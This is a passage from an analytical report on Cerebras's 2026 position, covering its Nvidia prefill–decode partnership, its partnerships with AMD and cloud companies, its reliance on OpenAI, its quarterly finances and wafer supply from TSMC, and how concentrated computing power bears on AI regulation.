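1. Dynamo, Nvidia's open-source scheduling software, chooses GPUs for the prompt, taking into account which parts of it they have already processed.
2. A GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, reads the prompt and builds the KV cache.
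3. KVPortal, a Cerebras program that runs on the GPUs, sends the cache over Ethernet straight into the memory of the Cerebras machines.
4. CS-3s write the answer.

The transfer in step 3 is extra work that a single machine would avoid. In the earlier example of Llama 3.3 70B with 100,000 tokens of text, four CS-3s need at least 55 milliseconds to receive the cache. Processing the prompt themselves would take them at least 220 milliseconds at their peak rate, because it requires about two calculations per weight for each token, or 14 quadrillion in all, before counting attention. The transfer is therefore worthwhile on paper, especially as the wafers can generate other users' answers while the cache arrives.

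On a real network, a congested link or a queue for the wafers could use up much of the time saved (GeekRadar, *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines*, 2026). The CS-4 should help, because it doubles the bandwidth of each wafer's connection to 2.4 terabits (300 gigabytes) per second (AI Infra Summit, 2026).

### Three partners and one measurement

Nvidia was the third large company to agree to such a system with Cerebras in 2026.

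| Partner | Announced | Prefill hardware | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | March | Trainium3 | has early access to Cerebras's software |
| AMD | July | Instinct GPUs | in service on Cerebras's cloud |
| Nvidia | December | GB300 NVL72 | first customer sites under way; due on Cerebras's cloud by the end of the year |

Amazon promised "dramatically higher capacity" from using the CS-3 only for decode. AMD (2026) modelled Kimi K2.6 running on its Helios racks together with Cerebras wafers, and forecast up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as with wafers alone.

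Talpade (2026) reports in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* that throughput per megawatt rose fivefold on 14 November, when Cerebras moved prefill for its public GPT-OSS-120B service to AMD GPUs. Answers appeared as fast as before. The result is more convincing than a modeled estimate because it comes from a live service. But the chart covers only about four hours, and throughput also depends on how many requests come in.

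The comparison is again with CS-3s working alone, so it mostly shows how poorly the wafers had been used, not that the combination uses less energy than GPUs would. If prefill takes up a share *p* of the wafers' time, moving it elsewhere can multiply their output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). A fivefold gain therefore implies that *p* was at least 80 percent, unless the move also freed memory for more users. SambaNova found that decode takes most of the time in its set-ups, but a wafer decodes so quickly that prefill can easily take longer. Until November, Cerebras's expensive wafers probably spent most of their time on prefill, the work they do worst.

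Other services will gain more or less than this, depending on their mix of prompts and answers. *Characterizing Performance Tradeoffs in Heterogeneous GPU-Wafer-Scale Accelerator Systems* (2026) concludes that the benefit of combining GPUs and wafers depends mainly on how well the work can be split and how well each part suits the hardware it runs on.

Nvidia and Cerebras have published no speed or power figures for their joint system. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) notes that they also haven't given the ratio of GPUs to wafers, so outsiders can't work out how much power a site would need.

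These systems also bring back a reliance on CUDA, because the GPUs can run prefill with vLLM or a similar program, and those programs use CUDA on Nvidia hardware. Using other people's prefill software saves Cerebras some work. Partners can also bring their own scheduler and take only the decode software and KVPortal from Cerebras. But a new model architecture has to work on both kinds of machine, and the GPUs have to produce a KV cache that the wafers can use.

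### Ally and component

Many data centers already have Nvidia racks, and the joint design makes it easier to add Cerebras machines to them. An operator can put CS-3s in the same cluster, schedule them with Dynamo, and move the GPUs to other work when demand for fast answers falls. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia and Cerebras Team Up to Split AI Inference in Two*, points out that the companies announced a reference design, with no supply contract, volumes or named customers. Nvidia has not committed itself to buying any wafers, so Barron's was a little generous in writing that the deal turned Cerebras's biggest threat into an ally, as reported in Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026).

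The deal also makes Cerebras's hardware one component of a system that Nvidia's software schedules. Nvidia sells a competing component, the Groq 3 LPX rack, which came out of its licensing deal with Groq. The rack is in full production and does the same job beside Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. The plan for 2027 pairs Vera Rubin with Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5, so buyers of those GPUs will be able to choose between Cerebras's systems and the Groq rack.

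Cerebras's lead in bandwidth is much smaller over the LPX than over a GPU. By the makers' specifications, an LPX rack has a total bandwidth of about 38 petabytes per second, while three WSE-3s, which together hold about as much memory, have 63. The CS-4 doubles the WSE-3's bandwidth, but Nvidia will presumably improve its chip too.

Because Dynamo is open source, Nvidia can't easily shut Cerebras out of it, and Cerebras has its own scheduling software and other partners for prefill. But Nvidia's engineers decide which hardware to optimise Dynamo for first. Standard Ethernet lets customers add CS-3s to a GPU cluster, but it also makes the CS-3s easier to replace later.

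When Cerebras shares the work with GPUs, part of what a customer spends on fast inference goes to the GPUs. If each wafer also produces more tokens, the customer needs fewer wafers for the same traffic. Cerebras can still sell everything it makes while demand exceeds supply, which Talpade says is the case now.

The two companies are also considering a closer combination, which would separate the attention part of each layer from the rest. If GPUs handled attention, the KV caches could stay in their much larger memory, which would ease Cerebras's worst shortage. But data would have to cross between the machines twice per layer for every token, or 160 times for Llama 3.3 70B. If each crossing took 5 microseconds, as a transfer between CS-3s does today, the crossings would add 800 microseconds per token and limit a single answer to 1,250 tokens per second, about half of Cerebras's current speed.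 The design would need a faster link, and the companies are exploring NVLink Fusion, which Nvidia owns.

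## Customers, finances and dependence on few suppliers

Cerebras earns most of its revenue from very few customers. In 2024, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 accounted for 85 percent of it. In 2025, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, together accounted for 86 percent. Cerebras's total revenue grew by about $220 million that year, but revenue from other customers grew only from about $44 million to $71 million.

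OpenAI has since become a major customer, accounting for 34 percent of Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (Prior, 2026). That is about $72 million in three months, as much as all customers except G42 and MBZUAI paid in all of 2025. Cerebras now depends less on Abu Dhabi, but in August it still warned investors about "its dependence on a limited number of significant customers" and named OpenAI, G42, MBZUAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS).

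### The agreement with OpenAI

In January 2026 Cerebras announced that OpenAI would deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computers, in a deal worth more than $20 billion. Data center companies often measure capacity by electrical power, because power limits how many machines a site can run. The price works out at about $27 million per megawatt.

OpenAI's commitment runs through 2028, and most of the revenue from it is still years away. Cerebras expects about $950 million of core revenue in 2026 and three times as much in 2027. Even if all of that came from OpenAI, more than $16 billion of the deal would remain for 2028 and later.

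OpenAI, a Cerebras customer, also lent the company $1 billion in January, which helped it build capacity before it had the proceeds of its IPO. At the end of June, Cerebras still owed about $918 million, of which $736 million was due within a year, according to its balance sheet.

OpenAI has rights to terminate the contract, so the $20 billion is not guaranteed. Exclusivity terms also bar Cerebras from some sales to named competitors of OpenAI, which keeps some very fast hardware away from them. Few companies run frontier models on a large scale, so each one that Cerebras can't serve freely is a big loss as it tries to find more customers.

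### Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft

The large cloud companies could bring Cerebras many more users that it would otherwise have to find itself. AWS signed a multiyear partnership with Cerebras in March 2026, and Cerebras expects their joint service to reach Amazon Bedrock, where AWS customers rent AI models, in the first quarter of 2027. Oracle will offer Cerebras's inference technology from 2027, according to 凤凰网's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026).

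Microsoft is the newest of the three. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, told analysts on 12 November that the companies had signed their agreement a month earlier and that revenue should start in the first quarter of 2027. Cerebras gave few other details. Wheatley (2026) suspected in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that the new deals were small, because Cerebras's backlog (contracted revenue not yet earned) rose only from about $25 billion to $26 billion during the quarter.

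That is a fair worry about AWS and Oracle, but it probably doesn't apply to Microsoft. If the companies signed in mid-October, after the quarter had ended, the $26 billion would not include their agreement. The backlog for the end of December should be a better guide to the agreement's size.

Oracle may also diversify Cerebras's business less than it seems to. Prior cites an estimate by the rating agency S&P that OpenAI accounts for roughly half of Oracle's backlog. If OpenAI cut its spending, Cerebras's largest contract and one of its new sales channels would suffer at the same time.

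### Results in 2026

Cerebras reports its results under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US rules, and also using its own "core" measures. Core revenue leaves out pass-through revenue, which earns almost no profit, and adds back the cost of warrants given to customers. If a customer pays $100 for computing and receives warrants worth $15, the warrants count as a discount under GAAP. Cerebras then reports $85 of GAAP revenue and $100 of core revenue.

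| Millions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| – from hardware | 110.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| – from cloud and other services | 82.8 | 126.0 | 141.9 |
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
| GAAP gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| GAAP operating loss | 15 | 477 | about 224 |
| Core operating loss | 3.5 | about 34 | about 32 |

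Warrants reduced third-quarter GAAP revenue by $36.4 million, according to 24/7 Wall St., so pass-through revenue must have been about $16 million. Leaving out pass-through revenue is reasonable and makes Cerebras look smaller. Adding back the warrants is more generous to Cerebras, because a discount paid in shares still costs existing shareholders money. For each dollar of core revenue, Cerebras gave customers about 21 cents in warrants in the second quarter and 16 cents in the third.

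The discount should become less important as revenue grows. At the end of June, Cerebras still had $1.13 billion of warrants to deduct from future revenue, about 4 percent of its backlog. That share will rise if it gives customers more warrants.

Cerebras is also moving from selling computers to renting them out. Cloud revenue rose 265 percent in a year and made up two-thirds of the third-quarter total, while hardware revenue fell 29 percent. Cloud contracts bring steadier income than hardware sales, but Cerebras has to build the machines and find data center space for them before it earns anything.

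### Margins and losses

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the product. Cerebras's core gross margin fell from 47 percent in the first quarter to 41 percent in the second, and in August the company expected 38 to 40 percent for the third. The decline was sharper in the cloud business, where the core margin fell from 53 to 42 percent in three months. New data centers may explain part of the decline, since their costs start before they are full.

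Some press comparisons made the third quarter look worse than it was. 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) compared a gross margin of 20 percent with a forecast of 35.7 percent. With operating expenses of $266.2 million, a 20 percent margin implies an operating loss of about $224 million. Adding back $155.1 million of stock given to employees and $36.4 million of warrants leaves a loss of about $32 million, which matches the core operating margin of −14 percent that Wheatley reported. The 20 percent is therefore a GAAP figure, whereas analysts probably forecast the core margin.

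The reported core profit calls for equal caution. 凤凰网 reported a core net profit of $29.8 million and described it as a return to profit. But Cerebras made a core operating loss, so it reached that profit only with about $62 million from outside its operations. The most likely source is interest on the IPO proceeds, as Cerebras held $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

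Stock compensation of $377 million, much of it connected with the IPO, also accounts for most of the large loss in the second quarter. The profit Cerebras reported for the same quarter of 2025 was just as unusual, because it included a $363 million gain from cancelling a liability. Cerebras's computing business lost money in both quarters.

### Doubts about the business

Investors have become much more sceptical since May. Cerebras's shares reached $386.34 on 14 May, more than twice the IPO price of $185. They fell nearly 20 percent in August after the second-quarter results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations*. On 30 November they closed about 46 percent below the IPO price, Inquisitr reported.

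The partnership with Nvidia, the largest company in the industry, lifted Cerebras's shares by about 26 percent the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). On 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, a Cerebras customer, was almost 20 percent below its fourth-quarter revenue target. Cerebras's shares fell nearly 18 percent the following day, and this news about one customer wiped out most of the gain from the Nvidia deal. The shares closed at $105.36, about 6 percent above their price before the deal.

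Prior reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue has stayed at around $50 billion since September. OpenAI has made very large commitments to several suppliers, and it can't meet all of them without much more revenue or outside money. It may still honour its contract with Cerebras, since a company short of computing power might keep paying for its fastest machines.

Cerebras has two answers to the criticism that it has too few customers: its other customers and its cloud partnerships. Its August release lists the coding companies Cognition and Lovable, the security firm CrowdStrike, the drug maker GSK and several others. None has disclosed a contract close to the size of OpenAI's, so the list shows varied demand more than financial independence. The cloud partnerships are the better answer, but they won't provide much evidence until 2027.

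The need for capital is a more serious concern. At 25 kilowatts per wafer, 750 megawatts could power at most 30,000 CS-3s. Xie and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that the parts for each system cost $450,000, which would bring the total to $13.5 billion. The CS-4 uses about twice the power per wafer, so the same electricity would run half as many. If each cost about the same to build, the total would be about $7 billion, excluding buildings. Cerebras can use OpenAI's payments to fund later machines, but it has to pay for the early ones first. Feldman told analysts in November that the company was evaluating its financing options.

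Cerebras is also short of data center space. In August it had just over 600 megawatts running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, less than OpenAI's order alone. Cerebras described a pipeline of further sites with gigawatts of capacity, but it would still have to lease these sites and get them running. Selling hardware to operators that already have space would help. Feldman expects long waits for GPUs to create such sales, and the joint design with Nvidia makes them easier.

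Customers may also stop needing Cerebras. Amazon unveiled a competing inference chip, Trainium3SR, on the same day that Cerebras and Nvidia announced their partnership. In October 2025 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced plans for 10 gigawatts of processors designed by OpenAI, about 13 times the power of its Cerebras order. Amazon and OpenAI both signed with Cerebras despite having their own chips, but they may be buying its wafers to cover a gap until their own designs are fast enough.

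Stock analysts remain more optimistic than the market. Prior counts 11 analysts, with an average price target of $210.18, about double the closing price on 4 December. They expect about $3 billion of revenue in 2027. Cerebras's fourth-quarter forecast of $310 million to $330 million in core revenue is an early test. That would be an increase of almost 40 percent from the third quarter, after growth of about 10 percent in each of the two previous quarters.

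### One source of wafers

Cerebras has avoided some of the worst shortages in the industry. It uses neither HBM, which GPU makers compete to buy, nor CoWoS, a packaging method in which TSMC mounts processors and HBM side by side on a silicon base. It also makes its wafer on a 5-nanometre process, while many newer chips need scarce 3-nanometre capacity.

This advantage is real but limited. A joint system with Nvidia or AMD needs GPUs for prefill, and those GPUs use HBM and advanced packaging. Customers who can't get enough GPUs can still run prefill on wafers, but they lose much of the extra output that makes the joint systems attractive. Cerebras's companion servers also need large amounts of ordinary memory. If Cerebras moves a later wafer to a 3-nanometre process, it would have to compete with other chip companies for manufacturing capacity.

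TSMC makes every Cerebras wafer. When Cerebras went public, TSMC had made almost no long-term commitment to reserve capacity for it. In August Cerebras announced that it had secured the wafers it needed for "continued growth", but didn't give a volume, price or duration. The announcement is encouraging for 2027, but it doesn't show that TSMC would have to keep supplying Cerebras in a severe shortage.

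Cerebras is a tiny customer of TSMC by volume. Even 10,000 wafers a year, enough to complete the OpenAI order with CS-3s in three years, would be less than 0.1% of the more than 16 million TSMC can process annually. TSMC could easily fit in that order, but it has little reason to put Cerebras ahead of Nvidia or Apple.

Moving to another factory would be difficult because the new manufacturer would have to reproduce the wiring between dies that Cerebras developed with TSMC. Cerebras would also have to adapt its design to the new factory's process and prove again that it could work around defects. Companies with ordinary chips face similar difficulties when they switch factories, but they don't need the extra wiring. Assembly is less of a bottleneck, because Cerebras uses three contract manufacturers, Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS, and planned to increase its manufacturing capacity more than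 tenfold in 2026.

### Concentration among designers, factories and buyers

Nvidia dominates chip design, but its revenue overstates its lead. Google and Amazon use many of their chips themselves and rent out others through their clouds, so chip sales leave out much of what they have built. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power and that Google's and Amazon's provided much of the rest, though the balance may have shifted since then.

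Google's and Amazon's chips therefore constrain Nvidia more than Cerebras does. Google and Amazon can spread the cost of a chip over their own large demand, and neither needs outside customers to survive. Cerebras matters more to buyers that want very fast answers and have no chip of their own, although some of them will now get Cerebras machines as part of an Nvidia system.

Manufacturing is more concentrated than design. TSMC makes Cerebras's wafers as well as the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. An earthquake, blockade or long power cut in Taiwan would disrupt supplies of all these chips, so buying a mixture would give customers little protection. Groq is a partial exception because it chose Samsung in 2023 to make its next generation of chips. Nvidia's licence for Groq's technology may therefore do more to spread manufacturing beyond TSMC than Cerebras's success.

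OpenAI and a handful of cloud companies place most of the biggest orders, and they depend on one another, as Oracle's exposure to OpenAI shows. Nvidia sells to all of them and can absorb a cut in orders from one. Cerebras is much less protected because a third of its revenue comes from OpenAI. Large buyers can also demand loans on good terms, warrants or exclusivity, as Cerebras's contracts show.

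### Computing power as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that this concentration has an advantage, because it gives governments a practical way to regulate advanced AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centers, which are hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and stop a particular buyer from getting them, neither of which is easy with data or algorithms. And because very few companies can make the chips, a regulator needs the cooperation of only a few firms to track where they go.

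Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power. A policy that relies on a few suppliers also gives the government a reason to tolerate their dominance.

A second chip designer using the same foundry weakens the argument only slightly. TSMC still knows how many wafers it makes and for whom, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The United States already imposes export controls on foundries. Under a January 2025 rule, they must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless it meets certain conditions, such as coming from an approved designer.

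Regulators would have more to do further down the supply chain, where they would need sales records from another company and have to oversee another cloud service. If they wanted chips to report their location, Cerebras would have to build that feature separately from Nvidia.

They would also have to choose their units carefully. US export rules from October 2023 multiply a chip's peak speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the number of bits in each calculation, and restrict chips that score 4,800 or more. The WSE-3 performs 15,600 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, so it scores about 250,000, or 52 times the threshold. The rule covers it only because the wafer is so large. A Groq 3 LPU has far less arithmetic power than a Rubin GPU but much more memory bandwidth, so a regulator that counted only arithmetic would greatly underestimate how quickly such a chip could run a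 trained model.
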